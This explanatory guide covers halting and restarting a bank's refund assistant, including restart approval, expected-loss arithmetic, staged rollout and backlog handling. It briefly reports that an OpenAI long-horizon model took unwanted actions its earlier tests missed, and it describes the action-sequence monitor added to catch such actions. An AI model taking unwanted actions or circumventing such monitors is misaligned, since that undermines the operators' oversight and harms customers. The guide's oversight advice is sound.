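Anybody on duty should be able to halt the assistant, but restarting it needs more care. The bank could require agreement from two named people, one who understands the fault and one who is responsible for harm to customers. The fallback should not be paid for from either person's budget. If a regulator or the supplier ordered the halt, the bank also needs their permission to restart.

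OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company restored access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had paused access because, during limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that the company's earlier tests hadn't caught.

OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Users can also inspect the model's actions more easily.

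Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. By 20 July, several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

Testing against the original failures is a good basis for a restart, because a general test had already missed them. The evidence is limited, though, because OpenAI rated the severity itself and doesn't say how many replays it ran. It acknowledges that the model may not repeat the same action in a replay, so a clean result can mean that the dangerous situation never arose. OpenAI also doesn't say who approved the restart or how many missed actions would have prevented it.

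### The pressure to restart early

An expensive fallback gives managers a reason to accept weak evidence that a fault is fixed. Suppose the bank has lost the whole assistant and hires nine temporary reviewers at €30 an hour. They cost €270 an hour in total, so another 12 hours of testing would cost €3,240. If there is a 10% chance that the fault remains and it would cost €50,000, restarting now would cost €5,000 on average. Testing is therefore cheaper if it would find the fault.

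A manager who is tired of the bills may put the chance at 5%. The expected loss is then €2,500, and an immediate restart looks better. Since nobody knows the true probability, the bank should write its restart criteria before any halt, when there are no bills to influence the decision.

A partial restart can also reduce the pressure. If the bank restores only small refunds and caps the possible loss at €5,000, a 10% chance of losing that amount gives an expected loss of €500, and an early return makes sense. This doesn't work for account freezes, because the bank can't cap their harm in euros.

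### Restoring traffic in stages

The bank can gather evidence while reviewers are still deciding refunds. The assistant proposes a decision on each request but cannot issue refunds, and the reviewer decides without seeing the proposal. A second person checks every disagreement, since the reviewer may be wrong.

At 25 refunds an hour, this gives 600 comparisons in a day. If the assistant makes no mistakes in *n* cases, its true error rate is probably below about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), or 0.5% here. This figure applies only to ordinary requests, so the bank also has to replay the requests that led to the halt.

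The assistant can then pay a tenth of the small refunds, later half of them, and finally all refunds. OpenAI likewise restored tool use one workload at a time after its July pause. If the supplier has changed the model or its filters in the meantime, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, the bank has to test the new combination first.

Each stage also needs enough capacity. In one outage of about 40 minutes, OpenAI had accidentally routed too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of its available capacity.

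Reviewers should stay on duty for some time after the service appears to have recovered. On 23 July, OpenAI's services had begun to recover by 11:16 a.m., but the infrastructure provider's automatic protection against attacks then dropped traffic in more regions. The trouble lasted until 2:26 p.m.

### The backlog and the decisions made meanwhile

Work that accumulates during a pause can cause a new failure when the pause ends. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 4 March, a protective mechanism had paused part of the system that assigns computing capacity to models. Other programs kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, the queued changes all ran at once and took many of the programs that run the models out of service. Errors and delays lasted about 30 minutes.

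The bank should release old refund requests gradually, after checking that nobody has already paid them. If 200 requests are waiting and the bank releases ten an hour on top of the usual 25, it will clear the backlog in 20 hours. Urgent requests should go to reviewers instead of waiting their turn.

Staff also have to review what the assistant did before the halt. If the fault began six hours earlier, they have about 150 refunds to check, which takes 15 hours at six minutes each.

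The restarted assistant shouldn't overturn decisions that reviewers made while it was halted. If its result differs from a reviewer's, a second reviewer can look at the case. Nobody has judged the cases that a timeout default decided. The bank should list these and review the refusals first, so that customers with valid claims get their money without having to appeal. A named person should decide what happens to any temporary freeze still in place, even after the queue is empty.
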